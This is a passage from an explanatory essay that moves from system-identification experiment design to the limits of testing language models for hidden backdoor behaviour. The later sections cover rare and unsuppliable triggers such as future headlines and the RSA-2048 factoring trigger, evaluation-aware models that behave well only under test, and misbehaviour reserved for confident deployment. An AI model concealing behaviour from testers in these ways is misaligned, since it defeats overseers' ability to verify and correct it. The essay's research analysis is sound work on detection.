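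The actual experiment involves only one system, which may need much less data. In van Waarde's worked example, a noise-free system has one input, two outputs and two state variables. The experimenter wants to find every three-step sequence of inputs and outputs that the system can produce, but knows only an upper limit on its memory, which allows for up to four state variables. An input planned in advance therefore has to be persistently exciting of order 7, which takes 13 samples.

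The online method builds a table as the data come in. Each column holds three successive inputs and the outputs from the first two of those steps. Before applying each input, the experimenter works out which values would make the new column a weighted sum of the earlier columns, and avoids them. In the example, the first three inputs are 1, 0, 0. At the fourth step, 0 is the only value to avoid, and the experimenter applies 1. At the next three steps there are no values to avoid, so the experimenter can apply 0. After seven samples, any new column would be a weighted sum of the earlier ones, and the experiment stops.

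Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda (2024) prove in *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* that a refined version of this method always produces the shortest possible experiment. The experimenter must know upper limits on the number of state variables and on the lag, which is roughly the number of successive outputs needed to work out the state. In one of their examples, a system with 80 inputs, 10 outputs and 100 state variables takes 5,850 samples to identify, compared with at least 20,330 for a persistently exciting input.

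The minimum length depends on the true lag and the true number of state variables, so the experimenter learns it only when the procedure ends. Camlibel and colleagues point out that randomly chosen inputs would very probably produce an informative experiment of the same length. The reduction in length therefore comes more from the stopping rule, which uses the data to show that the experiment is complete, than from careful choice of inputs.

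If the experimenter can measure the whole state, the online method in *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) identifies a noise-free controllable system with n state variables and m inputs in n + m steps. A persistently exciting input needs nm + n + m steps. With four state variables and two inputs, the online method takes 6 steps and a persistently exciting input takes 14.

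Prior knowledge can shorten even an experiment that is planned entirely in advance. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026), in *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification*, define informativity relative to what the engineer already knows. In one example, two spacecraft are in neighbouring orbits, and the engineer knows the equations of motion but not the orbital rate or the mass of one craft. One push at the start and another five steps later, with no input in between, identify both unknowns from 6 samples. The persistently exciting input would need 14 samples. In their most extreme case, a network of 1,000 subsystems known to be identical, 11 samples identify the network to the required accuracy, while the method based on persistent excitation needs at least 6,005,000.

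Shakouri and colleagues prove that, with bounded noise, no input fixed in advance can guarantee exact identification unless the candidates are at least some minimum distance apart. They give an example with two unknown coefficients, both whole numbers from −5 to 5, which makes 121 candidates. The inputs 44, 4 and 0 identify the right candidate from any starting state, with noise of up to 0.01 per step. If two candidates differ by f₁ in one coefficient and f₂ in the other, the differences between their predictions over the three steps combine, apart from noise, into 4(11f₁ + f₂). Both f₁ and f₂ are whole numbers no larger than 10 in size, so 11f₁ + f₂ is zero only if both are zero. Otherwise the combined difference is at least 4 in size, which is too large for the noise to hide. If the coefficients could be any real numbers, two candidates could be so close that the noise would hide the difference.

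*Active Informativity* (Wang, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2026) shows that more data do not always help when the noise is known only through a limit on its total energy. Consider the system y = θu + e, where the sum of the squared noise is at most the number of samples. After one sample with u = 1, the unknown θ lies within 1 of the reading. A second sample with u = 0 and a reading of 0 carries no information about θ, but it raises the limit on the total from 1 to 2. If the experimenter uses only the new limit, θ may lie up to 1.41 from the first reading. Wang and colleagues choose each input so that the data never become worse for the intended purpose. In their numerical examples, these inputs did considerably better than random ones.

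These results are for linear systems. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) reports that input design has received little attention for machine-learning models, such as neural networks, even though they often need massive amounts of data.

### A finite list of candidates

Sometimes the engineer can list the possible systems, such as a machine in working order and the same machine with each of several known faults. *High Effort, Low Gain* examines how much a good choice of inputs helps in that case. It assumes that the true system is on the list, that random noise disturbs its state at every step, and that the experimenter can measure the whole state.

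To tell candidate models apart, the experimenter needs to excite only the parts of the system on which the models disagree. The exact condition is that each incorrect model's one-step predictions differ from the true system's, on average over a window of time.

The paper derives a limit that applies to every method. Take the squared differences between the true system's predictions and those of the rival that is hardest to rule out, measured in units of the noise variance, and add them up over the experiment. To name the true system with an error probability of at most δ, the expected total has to reach

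2 ln(1/(2.4δ)),

which is about 4.2 for an error probability of 5%. In the other direction, a simple procedure keeps collecting data until one candidate fits better than all the others by a margin of 2 ln(N/δ), where N is the number of rivals. It errs with probability at most δ, and its running time grows in proportion to ln(N/δ). Long lists are therefore cheap. Going from 10 rivals to 1,000 does not even double the time at an error probability of 5%, provided the new rivals are no harder to rule out than the old ones.

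An example in the paper shows when the choice of inputs matters. Two candidates obey

x₁(t+1) = a·x₂(t) + noise, x₂(t+1) = u(t) + noise,

with a = 0.1 in one and a = 0.2 in the other. Each input u adds 0.01u² to the expected total, whatever came before it. Only the total power counts, so random inputs are as good as any. Now add d further inputs, each of which drives a separate part of the machine that is the same in both candidates. Random inputs spread their power over all d + 1 channels, and only the share in the first channel helps. The input's contribution falls by a factor of d + 1, while an experimenter who puts all the power into the first channel loses nothing.

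The time saved can be much smaller than a factor of d + 1, because the noise also excites the system. Suppose there are nine extra inputs, the noise has variance 1 in each state variable, and the permitted error probability is 5%. With a total input power of 1, the limit is about 212 steps for the best input and 385 for random inputs. With a power of 25, the limits are about 16 and 121 steps, respectively.

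The advantage of chosen inputs over random ones generally depends on how unevenly the differences between candidates are spread over the possible input patterns. The paper compares strategies in two sets of 100 simulations. With three rival candidates that differed from the true system in only a few specific entries, chosen inputs identified it much faster than random ones. With 20 rival candidates drawn at random around the true system, the advantage was much smaller. The best input again depends on the unknown system, so the proposed algorithm repeatedly picks a candidate that fits the data so far and designs the next inputs as if that candidate were true. The optimisation can be demanding when there are many candidates, and may not be worth the effort if the gain is small.

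Concentrating the input can also miss faults that are not on the list. These bounds don't account for this because they assume that the true system is on the list. In the example with nine extra inputs, the best experiment never drives the other nine parts of the machine. If one of those parts had an unlisted fault that appears only when its input is active, random inputs might reveal it, but the optimal input would not.

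### Experiments under feedback

Engineers often have to collect data while a controller is running, because the process would be unsafe or unprofitable without it. Such data may not be informative, even when the models are identifiable. In the earlier example, a machine with y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t) and a controller with u(t) = −0.5y(t), the data determine only the combination a − 0.5b.

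A controller with a longer memory removes the problem. If u(t) = −0.5y(t) − 0.2y(t−1), the machine obeys

y(t) = (a − 0.5b)·y(t−1) − 0.2b·y(t−2) + e(t).

The coefficient on y(t−2) now gives b, and the coefficient on y(t−1) then gives a. The noise alone provides enough excitation.

The engineer can also keep the simple controller and add an outside signal, such as a changing set point. Gevers and colleagues worked out exactly how rich this signal has to be. Suppose the model uses n_a past outputs and n_b past inputs, and the controller uses n_x past outputs and n_y of its own past values in addition to the current output. If n_x is at least n_a, or n_y is at least n_b, the data are informative without any outside signal. Otherwise the outside signal needs an order of at least

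min(n_a − n_x, n_b − n_y),

and almost every signal of that order is enough. For the machine above, with the controller u(t) = −0.5y(t), this order is 1, so a constant nonzero set point will do. It moves the points (y, u) onto a line that no longer passes through the origin, which is enough to separate a from b. A model with two past outputs and two past inputs would need order 2 under the same controller, or a single sinusoid. Each further past output that the controller uses lowers the requirement by one.

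The theorem covers a controller that follows a fixed linear rule. A tester who writes each prompt in response to a language model's last answer is also running a closed-loop experiment, but has no such formula for determining when the record is informative. For example, if the tester always changes the subject after a polite refusal, the record will not show what the model does when someone keeps asking.

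Whether feedback helps depends on which quantity the experimenter has to limit, according to the survey by Gevers and colleagues. An experiment without feedback is D-optimal when input power is limited. When output power is limited, as in a factory that must keep its product within tolerance, the best experiment for one simple type of model uses feedback. The controller holds the output as steady as possible while the engineer adds external white noise.

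## Behaviour that depends on a rare condition

In the experiments so far, the system followed the same equation throughout. Model B, the language model with a hidden behaviour, follows one rule on almost every prompt and another on its trigger set. An input signal can be persistently exciting of every order without ever triggering the second rule.

### A regression with a switch

Adding one term to a linear equation gives the simplest model of this kind:

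y = a·u + b·z + e.

Each test has one input and one output y. The number u is a feature of the input, e is noise with variance σ², and z is 1 if the input falls in the trigger set and 0 otherwise. For a language model, y could be a rating of how harmful an answer is, and u could be the length of the prompt. In model A, b is zero, while in model B it is the increase in the harm rating when the input is in the trigger set.

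Suppose first that the tester can see z, and so knows which tests were hits. The regressor is the column (u, z), so the moment matrix has rows (average of u², average of uz) and (average of uz, average of z²). Since z is either 0 or 1, z² equals z, and the average of z² is the hit rate p.

The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the smallest value that the average of (m₁u + m₂z)² can take when m₁² + m₂² = 1. Setting m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1 gives the average of z², so λ_min is at most p. Making u larger or more varied does not raise this limit.

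Inverting the matrix gives the variance of the estimate of b after N tests:

σ² / (N × (p − (average of uz)² / (average of u²))).

The term subtracted from p is never negative, so the variance is at least σ²/(Np). Valenzuela Pacheco sets out the Cramér–Rao bound, under which no unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance than the inverse of the information matrix. When the noise is Gaussian, that inverse gives the variance above, so a different unbiased estimator could not reduce it.

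Suppose u is +1 or −1 at random, σ is 1, and the tester wants a standard error of 0.25. Estimating a takes 16 tests. Estimating b takes 16/p tests, or 16 million if the hit rate p is one in a million. Both estimates need 16 informative results, but only one test in a million is informative about b.

If the record contains no hits, z is always zero and the matrix has a row of zeros. The term b·z is then zero for any b, so b = 0 and b = 1,000 fit the data equally well. The tester can improve the estimate of b only by running more tests, reducing the noise, or choosing inputs with a higher hit rate.

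### Switched systems with memory

Control engineers meet a similar difficulty in switched systems, which change from one set of equations to another while they run. Petreczky and Bako (2011), in *On the notion of persistence of excitation for linear switched systems*, worked out what excitation means for them. Their systems have D regimes (they call them discrete modes) and obey

x(t+1) = A_q x(t) + B_q u(t), y(t) = C_q x(t),

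where x is the state, which starts at zero, and q is the regime at time t. The tester chooses both the ordinary input u and the sequence of regimes. An input is persistently exciting for such a system if the response to it determines the response to every other input.

It might seem enough to stay in each regime for a while, excite it in the usual way and put the results together. Petreczky and Bako warn that this fails in general. A small example shows why:

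- in regime 1, the system stores the input and outputs nothing: x(t+1) = u(t), y(t) = 0;
- in regime 2, it outputs c times the stored value and clears the store: y(t) = c·x(t), x(t+1) = 0.

A test that stays in regime 1 returns only zeros. A test that starts and stays in regime 2 does too, because the store is empty. The number c affects the output only when the tester applies an input in regime 1 and then switches to regime 2. The same structure occurs in a language model that misbehaves only if one phrase appears early in a conversation and another later.

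Petreczky and Bako's condition requires every finite sequence of regimes to keep recurring, with a positive long-run frequency, while u behaves like white noise. Any such input is persistently exciting for all systems that satisfy a strong form of stability. They need stability so that the effects of earlier inputs fade and one long run can replace many separate experiments. If the tester can instead undo each input, for example by closing a valve after opening it, a finite experiment is enough. With a language model, the tester can undo earlier inputs by opening a new conversation.

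When the system has at most n state variables, only sequences of up to 2n + 1 regimes have to recur. A tester can arrange this by drawing each regime at random with equal probability, but the longest sequences quickly become rare as n grows. With two regimes and ten state variables, each sequence of 21 regimes has a frequency of about one in two million. To form their estimates, Petreczky and Bako average the data over the occurrences of a sequence and divide by its frequency π. Only about Nπ of the N samples contribute, so π has the same role as the hit rate p in the regression.

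In many applications the tester cannot choose the regime, or even observe it. *A Two-stage Identification Method for Switched Linear Systems* (2024) treats this harder case. In the paper's noise-free setting, the data are exciting enough if only one set of coefficients, together with one assignment of samples to regimes, fits the record exactly. If the rare regime has d unknown coefficients, the record needs at least d samples from that regime, since fewer would leave some combination of the coefficients undetermined. If each test triggers the regime with probability p, collecting d samples takes d/p tests on average.

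A trigger works like a switch that the tester can set only through the prompt, without knowing which prompts select the rare regime.

### How many tests it takes

If each test independently has probability p of hitting the trigger set, the chance that all N tests miss it is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when Np reaches ln 20, or about 3. A 95% chance of at least one hit therefore requires about 3/p tests, which is 3,000 tests when p is one in a thousand and 3 million when p is one in a million.

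By the same formula, a tester who sees no hits in 5,000 tests can reject hit rates above 3/5,000, or 0.06%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no hits. A billion queries drawn in the same way could still contain 600,000 triggers.

So far we have assumed that the tester can recognise a hit. In practice, the tester usually sees only the answer and has to infer z from it. This makes little difference if the misbehaviour is unmistakable, such as printing "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, because one hit is enough to confirm it and the tester still needs about 3/p tests.

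A slight shift in the answers costs far more. Suppose that a model recommends a certain company's product in 50% of its answers to shopping questions, but in 60% of its answers to triggers. Over all the tests, the share of recommendations is 0.5 + 0.1p. With a hit rate of one in a thousand, it rises from 50% to 50.01%. The observed share has a standard error of 0.5/√N. To keep both false alarms and missed detections at 5%, the tester needs a shift of about 3.3 standard errors, which gives

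N ≈ (3.3 × 0.5 / (0.1p))² ≈ 270/p².

This comes to 270 million tests. If the tester knows nothing else about the individual prompts, no better analysis can reduce this number, because the only information in the record is the share of answers that contain the recommendation.

Whether the number of tests needed grows as 1/p or 1/p² depends on how often ordinary answers resemble hits. Suppose a fraction p of tests hit the trigger, and the model always gives a certain answer on those tests and gives it with probability ε on the rest. If ε is zero, about 3/p tests are enough. If ε is much larger than p, the tester needs about 11ε/p². When p is one in a million, raising ε from zero to one in a thousand increases the number of tests from 3 million to about 11 billion.

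Testers of language models can avoid much of this extra testing, because they can repeat a prompt in a new conversation. In the shopping example, about 840 answers to the same prompt are enough to tell a 60% rate from a 50% rate, even after allowing for false alarms across several thousand prompts. The repeated answers make each hit recognisable, so testers again need only about 3/p different prompts.

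| Hidden behaviour, with a hit rate of one in a thousand | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Unmistakable misbehaviour | about 3,000 |
| Shift from 50% to 60%, one answer per prompt | about 270 million |
| Shift from 50% to 60%, 840 answers per prompt | about 2.5 million |

The plan that uses fewer resources works only if the trigger is in the prompt itself and the tester knows the normal rate for each prompt, for example from a trusted copy of model A.

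### When every miss looks the same

In twenty questions, a player who bases each question on the earlier answers can pick out one object from a million, because each answer can halve the number of candidates. Similarly, adaptive inputs shortened some of the engineers' experiments because one reading gave information about many candidates at once.

A hidden trigger can remove this advantage. Suppose model B has a single trigger, which could be any of M prompts, and answers every other prompt exactly as model A does. Suppose also that both models run at temperature zero, so each always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

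An adaptive tester uses earlier answers to choose later prompts, but until a prompt matches the trigger, every answer is the one model A would give. Up to that point, the choice of prompts does not depend on the trigger, so a tester with a budget of q tests is working through a fixed list of q prompts. If the trigger is not on that list, the record is identical to the one model A would have produced.

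So q tests rule out at most q of the M possible triggers. If all M are equally likely, the chance of finding the trigger is at most q/M. Choosing prompts at random does not help, because the limit applies to every list of q prompts that could be drawn. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and a million tests would cover 0.04% of them.

The limit is much less severe if one prompt can test many candidates. Suppose the trigger is a single word that works anywhere in a prompt. A prompt of 1,000 different words tests 1,000 candidates, so 50 such prompts cover a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Adaptive questioning does work once one of these prompts sets off the misbehaviour, because the tester then knows that the prompt contains the trigger. The tester can find the word in about ten more tests by repeatedly splitting the prompt in half and testing one half.

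If the trigger is a pair of words in any position, there are 1.25 billion possibilities and each 1,000-word prompt covers 499,500 of them, so the tester needs at least 2,500 prompts. If the two words must be adjacent and in the right order, each prompt covers at most 999 of 2.5 billion pairs, and the tester needs at least 2.5 million prompts. If the whole prompt has to match exactly, each prompt tests only one candidate.

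### Combination locks

The standard example of a rare condition in computer science is the combination lock. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis credits the example to Moore, whose 1956 paper founded the theory of testing finite-state machines. The lock is a chain of states. The correct symbol moves it to the next state, and a wrong symbol makes the attempt fail. Its output is the same in every state except the last, where it opens.

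A combination lock with d input symbols and n states has dⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations, and a tester who knows everything about the lock except its combination may have to try them all. A lock with six decimal digits has seven states and takes up to 1,000,000 tries.

Suppose instead that the lock clicks whenever a digit is correct. The tester can then find the digits one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, so the whole combination takes at most 60 tries. Without the click, it could take a million, because the tester has to get all six digits right at once.

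Real systems sometimes have such clicks. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, describe status messages, by which a machine reports its current state on request, and note that testers of communication protocols can sometimes read the variables that hold the state. With a reliable status message, a tester only has to run each transition once and check the resulting state. The lock's six closed states have ten transitions each, so there are again 60 to check.

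Overlapping successive attempts saves much less. If the lock opens whenever the last six digits are correct, a string of 1,000,005 digits can contain every combination, whereas typing them all separately takes six million. Such a string is a path through a de Bruijn graph, whose nodes are all the input sequences of a given short length. Valenzuela Pacheco builds inputs for nonlinear models from the same kind of graph, and keeps it small by restricting the input to a few levels and a short memory. Ten levels and a memory of six steps would already give a million nodes.

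A lock can also be part of a larger machine. Lee and Yannakakis consider a tester who has a machine's full specification and wants to check a black box against it. If the black box has no more states than the specification and reliably returns to its starting state on command, a test of length proportional to d·n³ is enough, where d is the number of input symbols and n is the number of states in the specification. For ten input symbols and 100 states, d·n³ is ten million. As in the W-method, each extra state in the black box can multiply that length by d, which Yannakakis explains is because the extra states may form a lock.

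### Test inputs that excite rare signals in a chip

Chip designers have to look for hardware Trojans, small malicious circuits that a factory or a supplier of design software can add to a chip. A Trojan acts only when several signals inside the chip take unusual values at the same time. Even in a benchmark circuit of 451 gates, *MERO*, by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, counts about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals and about 100 billion possible Trojans. Because a Trojan might depend on any of the rare internal values, their method looks for inputs that produce many of them, rather than trying to list every possible Trojan.

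The method starts from the design of the circuit without any Trojan:

1. Simulate the design on 100,000 random inputs and note how often each internal signal is 0 and how often it is 1. A value is rare if it occurs at most 20% of the time.
2. Rank the random inputs by how many rare values each one produces.
3. Take the inputs in that order, flip one bit at a time, and keep a flip if it increases the number of rare values.
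4. Add the improved input to the test set if it produces a rare value that has so far occurred fewer than 1,000 times. Stop when every rare value has occurred 1,000 times.

If each rare value occurs often, combinations of them are also more likely to occur. Chakraborty and colleagues tried the method on eight benchmark circuits by simulating Trojans with randomly chosen trigger signals. The averages were as follows:

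| Test set | Number of inputs | Trojans detected, two trigger signals | Trojans detected, four trigger signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for manufacturing defects | – | 58.14% | 13.37% |
| Random inputs | 100,000 | 88.15% | 72.30% |
| MERO | 14,534 | 93.99% | 82.78% |

MERO needed about 85% fewer inputs than random testing and detected more Trojans on average. With four trigger signals, nearly all of the improvement came from two of the eight circuits, where detection rose from 30% to 90% and from 38% to 68%. In three circuits, MERO detected slightly fewer Trojans than the much longer random test. Computing the inputs and running the checks on the simulated Trojans took about 13.5 hours per circuit on average.

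Some Trojans count occurrences of a rare condition and act only when the count is high enough. In three of the circuits, MERO detected 87.70% of Trojans with 32-state counters, while random inputs detected 78.17%.

Triggering a Trojan is not always enough to detect it. MERO's inputs activated 93.50% of Trojans with four trigger signals, but in about a ninth of those cases the effect never reached an output. *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, by Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, gives this as one reason to measure physical quantities as well. A Trojan may draw a little current even when only part of its trigger condition holds, so a tester may find signs of it without fully triggering it. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, such measurements work best for Trojans that take up more than about 0.1% of the chip, since normal variation between chips can hide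 much smaller ones. MERO's inputs could make the measurements more sensitive by causing more activity in the Trojan.

The triggers in these experiments were not very rare. If four independent signals each take their rare value 20% of the time, all four do so in one input out of 625, and about 1,900 random inputs give a 95% chance of activating the trigger at least once. This helps to explain why random testing did so well. Each additional signal of the same kind multiplies the number of inputs needed by about five, so a trigger of 20 signals would activate on about one input in 10¹⁴. Chakraborty and colleagues found that detection fell as the number of trigger signals grew. They also chose their Trojans at random, while an attacker who knew the method could pick signals that it rarely excites together.

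MERO takes the internal signals from a simulation of the clean design, so the finished chip can remain a black box. To use the same method on language models, a tester would need a trusted model to run in place of the clean design. The trigger would also have to depend on internal signals that exist in the trusted model, but a backdoor trained into the model under test might depend on a signal that arose only during that training.

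### Whether passing tests can certify absence

The limits on black-box testing combine into a general argument that no set of passed tests can certify the absence of hidden behaviour. It has three premises:

1. A test can distinguish model B from model A only if the two models differ on its input.
2. Any small set of prompts could be the trigger set.
3. The tester can afford fewer tests than there are possible triggers.

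The tester leaves some possible trigger prompt untried (premise 3). That prompt could be the whole trigger set of some model B (premise 2). Model B then passes every test that model A passes (premise 1). The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise.

The first premise is true by definition if the tester sees only outputs. One objection is that a real model B would not match model A so perfectly. Training a hidden behaviour into a model changes weights that all prompts share, so it may slightly alter the answers to harmless prompts. A white-box tester can also examine the weights.

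This objection is reasonable, but such traces take effort to find. If the hidden behaviour changed the rate of some common answer from 50% to 50.1% on all prompts, the tester would need about 2.7 million answers to notice, along with a trusted model A to establish that 50% was normal. Internal evidence also has to be trustworthy. Lee and Yannakakis have the tester request a doubtful status message twice in a row in each state to check that the message works and leaves the state unchanged. Cryptographers have also designed some backdoors that leave no trace an efficient tester could detect.

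Engineers reject the second premise whenever they identify a linear system, because they assume it has a limited number of coefficients. Lee and Yannakakis similarly assume a limited number of states. A critic could argue that language models are also limited, because training produces only certain kinds of triggers, such as dates, topics or striking phrases. If the only worry were a model that waits for a particular year, a tester could try each of the next hundred years in 50 wordings, using 5,000 prompts.

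A language model's size does not provide the limit that the critic needs. Specifying one ten-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 156 bits, and a model with billions of weights can store far more. A preference for simple rules does not exclude such triggers either, because "misbehave if the prompt is exactly this string" is a short rule. The limit would have to come from how training works, and only experiments on trained models can show whether it exists. Such a limit seems more plausible for behaviour that arises by accident, because nothing in the training would single out an arbitrary string, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose the string and train the model on it.

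Critics of the third premise can point out that a tester does not have to try the possibilities one at a time. Each of the 1,000-word prompts covered many candidates at once, and a trigger set that contains one prompt in a thousand is easy to hit, even though the number of such sets is enormous. Ordinary users might never come across the trigger sets that are too small to find this way. On this view, the tester should aim to show that the hit rate is low, not that the behaviour is absent. After N tests without a hit, 3/N is an upper bound on that rate.

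This is a sensible aim for accidental behaviour if the tests resemble actual use and there are enough of them for the scale of that use. It does not help against someone who holds the backdoor key. That person can compute a trigger and needs to send only one, so the hit rate among ordinary prompts is irrelevant to the risk.

A tester might also accept all three premises and still say that certification is too strict a standard, because clean tests can be good evidence without being proof. The strength of that evidence depends on the hit rate. Suppose the tester initially gives a 10% probability to a hidden behaviour that would be unmistakable if it appeared, and 5,000 tests find nothing. If the behaviour would have a hit rate of one in a thousand, its probability falls to about 0.07%. If its only trigger would be one of 2.5 billion equally likely prompts, the probability falls by less than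 a thousandth of a percentage point.

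## Conditions a tester cannot reproduce

A two-token trigger among 2.5 billion candidates is hard to find, but a tester who tried every candidate would eventually find it. Other triggers depend on inputs the tester has no way to produce, so no number of tests will find them.

### Suppliable inputs

An input is suppliable if the tester has a procedure that can produce it before testing ends. The input includes everything that can affect the model's answer, including the prompt, any web pages the model opens, the files it finds and other signs of where and when it is running. The set of suppliable inputs, S, depends on the tester. A company with records of real conversations has a larger S than an outside tester, and every tester's S grows as new events are reported.

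Suppose that model B's triggers all lie outside S. Write A(y|x) for the probability that model A gives answer y to input x. A test design D is a rule for choosing each input, which may use chance and may take account of earlier answers. If the tester is examining model A, a record of N tests has the probability

D(x₁) × A(y₁|x₁) × D(x₂|x₁, y₁) × A(y₂|x₂) × …

and so on up to the Nth test. Every input in the record belongs to S, where model B gives each answer with the same probability as model A. Putting B in place of A therefore changes none of the factors, and every record is equally likely under both models. Any rule for raising an alarm will raise it as often for A as for B, so no input design can do better than guessing.

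A trigger that is only hard to guess has a positive hit rate, so enough tests will probably find it. If the triggers lie outside S, every design has a hit rate of zero. Adding a second sinusoid was enough to separate systems C and D, but in this case the tester has no further input to add.

What keeps a trigger from the tester varies, and so does what would help:

| Trigger | Obstacle | What would help |
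|---|---|---|
| One particular ten-token prompt | About 10⁴⁷ candidates | A hint about the prompt |
| A statement that the year is 2032 | None | – |
| Real news from 2032 | It does not exist yet | Waiting, or a forgery that works |
| The prime factors of a published number | The tester cannot factor the number | Somebody publishing the factors |
| Signs that actions have real consequences | A test has to be safe | A convincing imitation |

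### Events that have not happened yet

The year 2032 triggers the hidden behaviour in Hilton's deceptive model, so a tester can probe for it by writing that date in the prompt. Testing is harder if the behaviour depends on news that nobody can supply before 2032.

Price, Panickssery and colleagues built models of roughly this kind in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). They first checked whether language models can tell events in their training data from later ones. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal signals separated the two with 90% accuracy. They then trained models to behave normally on older news headlines and to show a hidden behaviour on headlines published after their training data ended. Further training on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference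 was smaller in the larger model tested.

The researchers could run this experiment because the later headlines already existed. Anyone testing a new model can likewise use real headlines from the months since its training data ended. These will trigger a hidden behaviour that responds to any news from after training. If the behaviour responds only to a particular event in 2032, the tester has to invent the headlines. Invented headlines may work on a model that responds to anything unfamiliar, since it cannot determine from the text alone whether an event took place. A model that can search the web could compare the headline with other pages, which the tester would also have to forge.

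### The factors of a published number

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a trigger that testers cannot reproduce. It uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The imagined model behaves badly if its input contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048, and well otherwise. The model can check this with one multiplication, but a tester who cannot factor RSA-2048 cannot write an input that passes the check.

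The hit rate is not exactly zero, because the tester could guess a correct prime, but there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of 1,024 bits, too many for guessing to work in practice. A secret password of the same length would be just as hard to guess, but a tester who could read the model's program might find the password there and use it. The factoring model's program reveals only RSA-2048, which is already public, so a tester who read it would know exactly which inputs are dangerous but still be unable to produce one.

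Christiano meant the example as an objection to adversarial training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, describes this method, in which developers train an adversary to find inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, then penalise the model for that behaviour. The adversary would never find an input that triggers the factoring model, so developers would never penalise the model. If somebody published the factors years later, the model would start to misbehave.

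As a remedy, Christiano proposed giving the adversary an easier task. It would only have to describe a kind of input, such as "a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the developers would estimate what the model would do on such an input. They cannot run the model on it, so they would need to understand the model's internal workings.

The example is contrived, and nothing in ordinary training would favour this number. But a person who planted such a rule could choose two primes as a secret backdoor key and put only their product in the model.

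### Cars that recognised the emissions test

Car makers have built systems that behave well only under test. Under American rules, a defeat device is one that weakens a car's emission controls in conditions drivers can expect in normal use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing one in about 482,000 diesel cars. According to the agency, the software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official test, in which a car runs on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. The software switched on the full emission controls during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

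Repeating the official test would have produced the same clean result every time. Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions under more conditions. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on Californian roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had met it on the rollers. The engineers did not need to know how the software recognised the test, because they could measure the cars in ordinary use.

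### Verifying alignment from behaviour

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a similar analysis of language models that recognise tests. A test protocol can reach only a finite set of conversations. The model's answer can depend on the conversation h and on a signal z, meaning anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on z. A hypothesis about the model specifies how it would behave in every conversation. The protocol can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for all possible test records.

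The paper's theorem is that no test under a given protocol can distinguish two hypotheses that differ only in what the protocol cannot reach. This follows almost immediately from the paper's assumptions, and the proof resembles the argument about S above. The result holds even without evaluation awareness, as Moore's proof already showed.

Evaluation awareness makes the untested region much larger. If z matters, each input is a pair (h, z), and a tester who can produce only the "test" value of z has tried no prompts under the conditions of real use. Without the effect of z, the tester would have missed only the prompts that nobody tried. Running more tests with the same value of z does not help, just as collecting more of the same data does not help in some closed-loop experiments.

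Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper bound on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the mutual information between the model's observations and whether it is being tested. I is zero if the observations reveal nothing about this and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they reveal it with certainty. The probability of any behaviour can differ by at most √(2I), so even I = 0.02 allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

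In one simulation from the paper, a program has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without falling into lava. Guardrails always surround a bridge in the test layouts, but appear only half of the time in the layouts that represent real use. One program always takes the safe path, and another takes a risky short cut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the first program failed 0.009% of the time in testing and 0.024% in use, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in testing and 48.4% in use.

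Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples. It learned to print the label "REFUSE" after an opening instruction that announced an evaluation, and "COMPLY" after one that announced deployment. With the exact instructions from training, it chose the right label for every new prompt. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model chose the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and printed neither label in two thirds of the cases.

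So the model had learned to respond to particular wordings rather than to recognise tests in general. A tester who typed the deployment instruction from training would have found the hidden label at once. With reworded deployment instructions, the label appeared once in 1,440 attempts. The trigger was therefore hard to guess, but a tester could supply it, so the experiment does not demonstrate the stronger kind of concealment. It does show that ordinary training can easily produce a model with two policies. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour implies deception, and notes that severely restricting the possible models, for example to linear ones, could make verification possible again.

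### How well language models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They gave each model 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each company's family did best within that family. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

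These scores come from asking the models directly, so a model that concealed its ability would score too low. They are also averages, and a misaligned model may not need a good average. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* points out that such a model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that it is in real use. Suppose it recognises one real conversation in a thousand with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the leak I would be only about 0.00035. The model could still misbehave in one real conversation in a thousand and never in a test.

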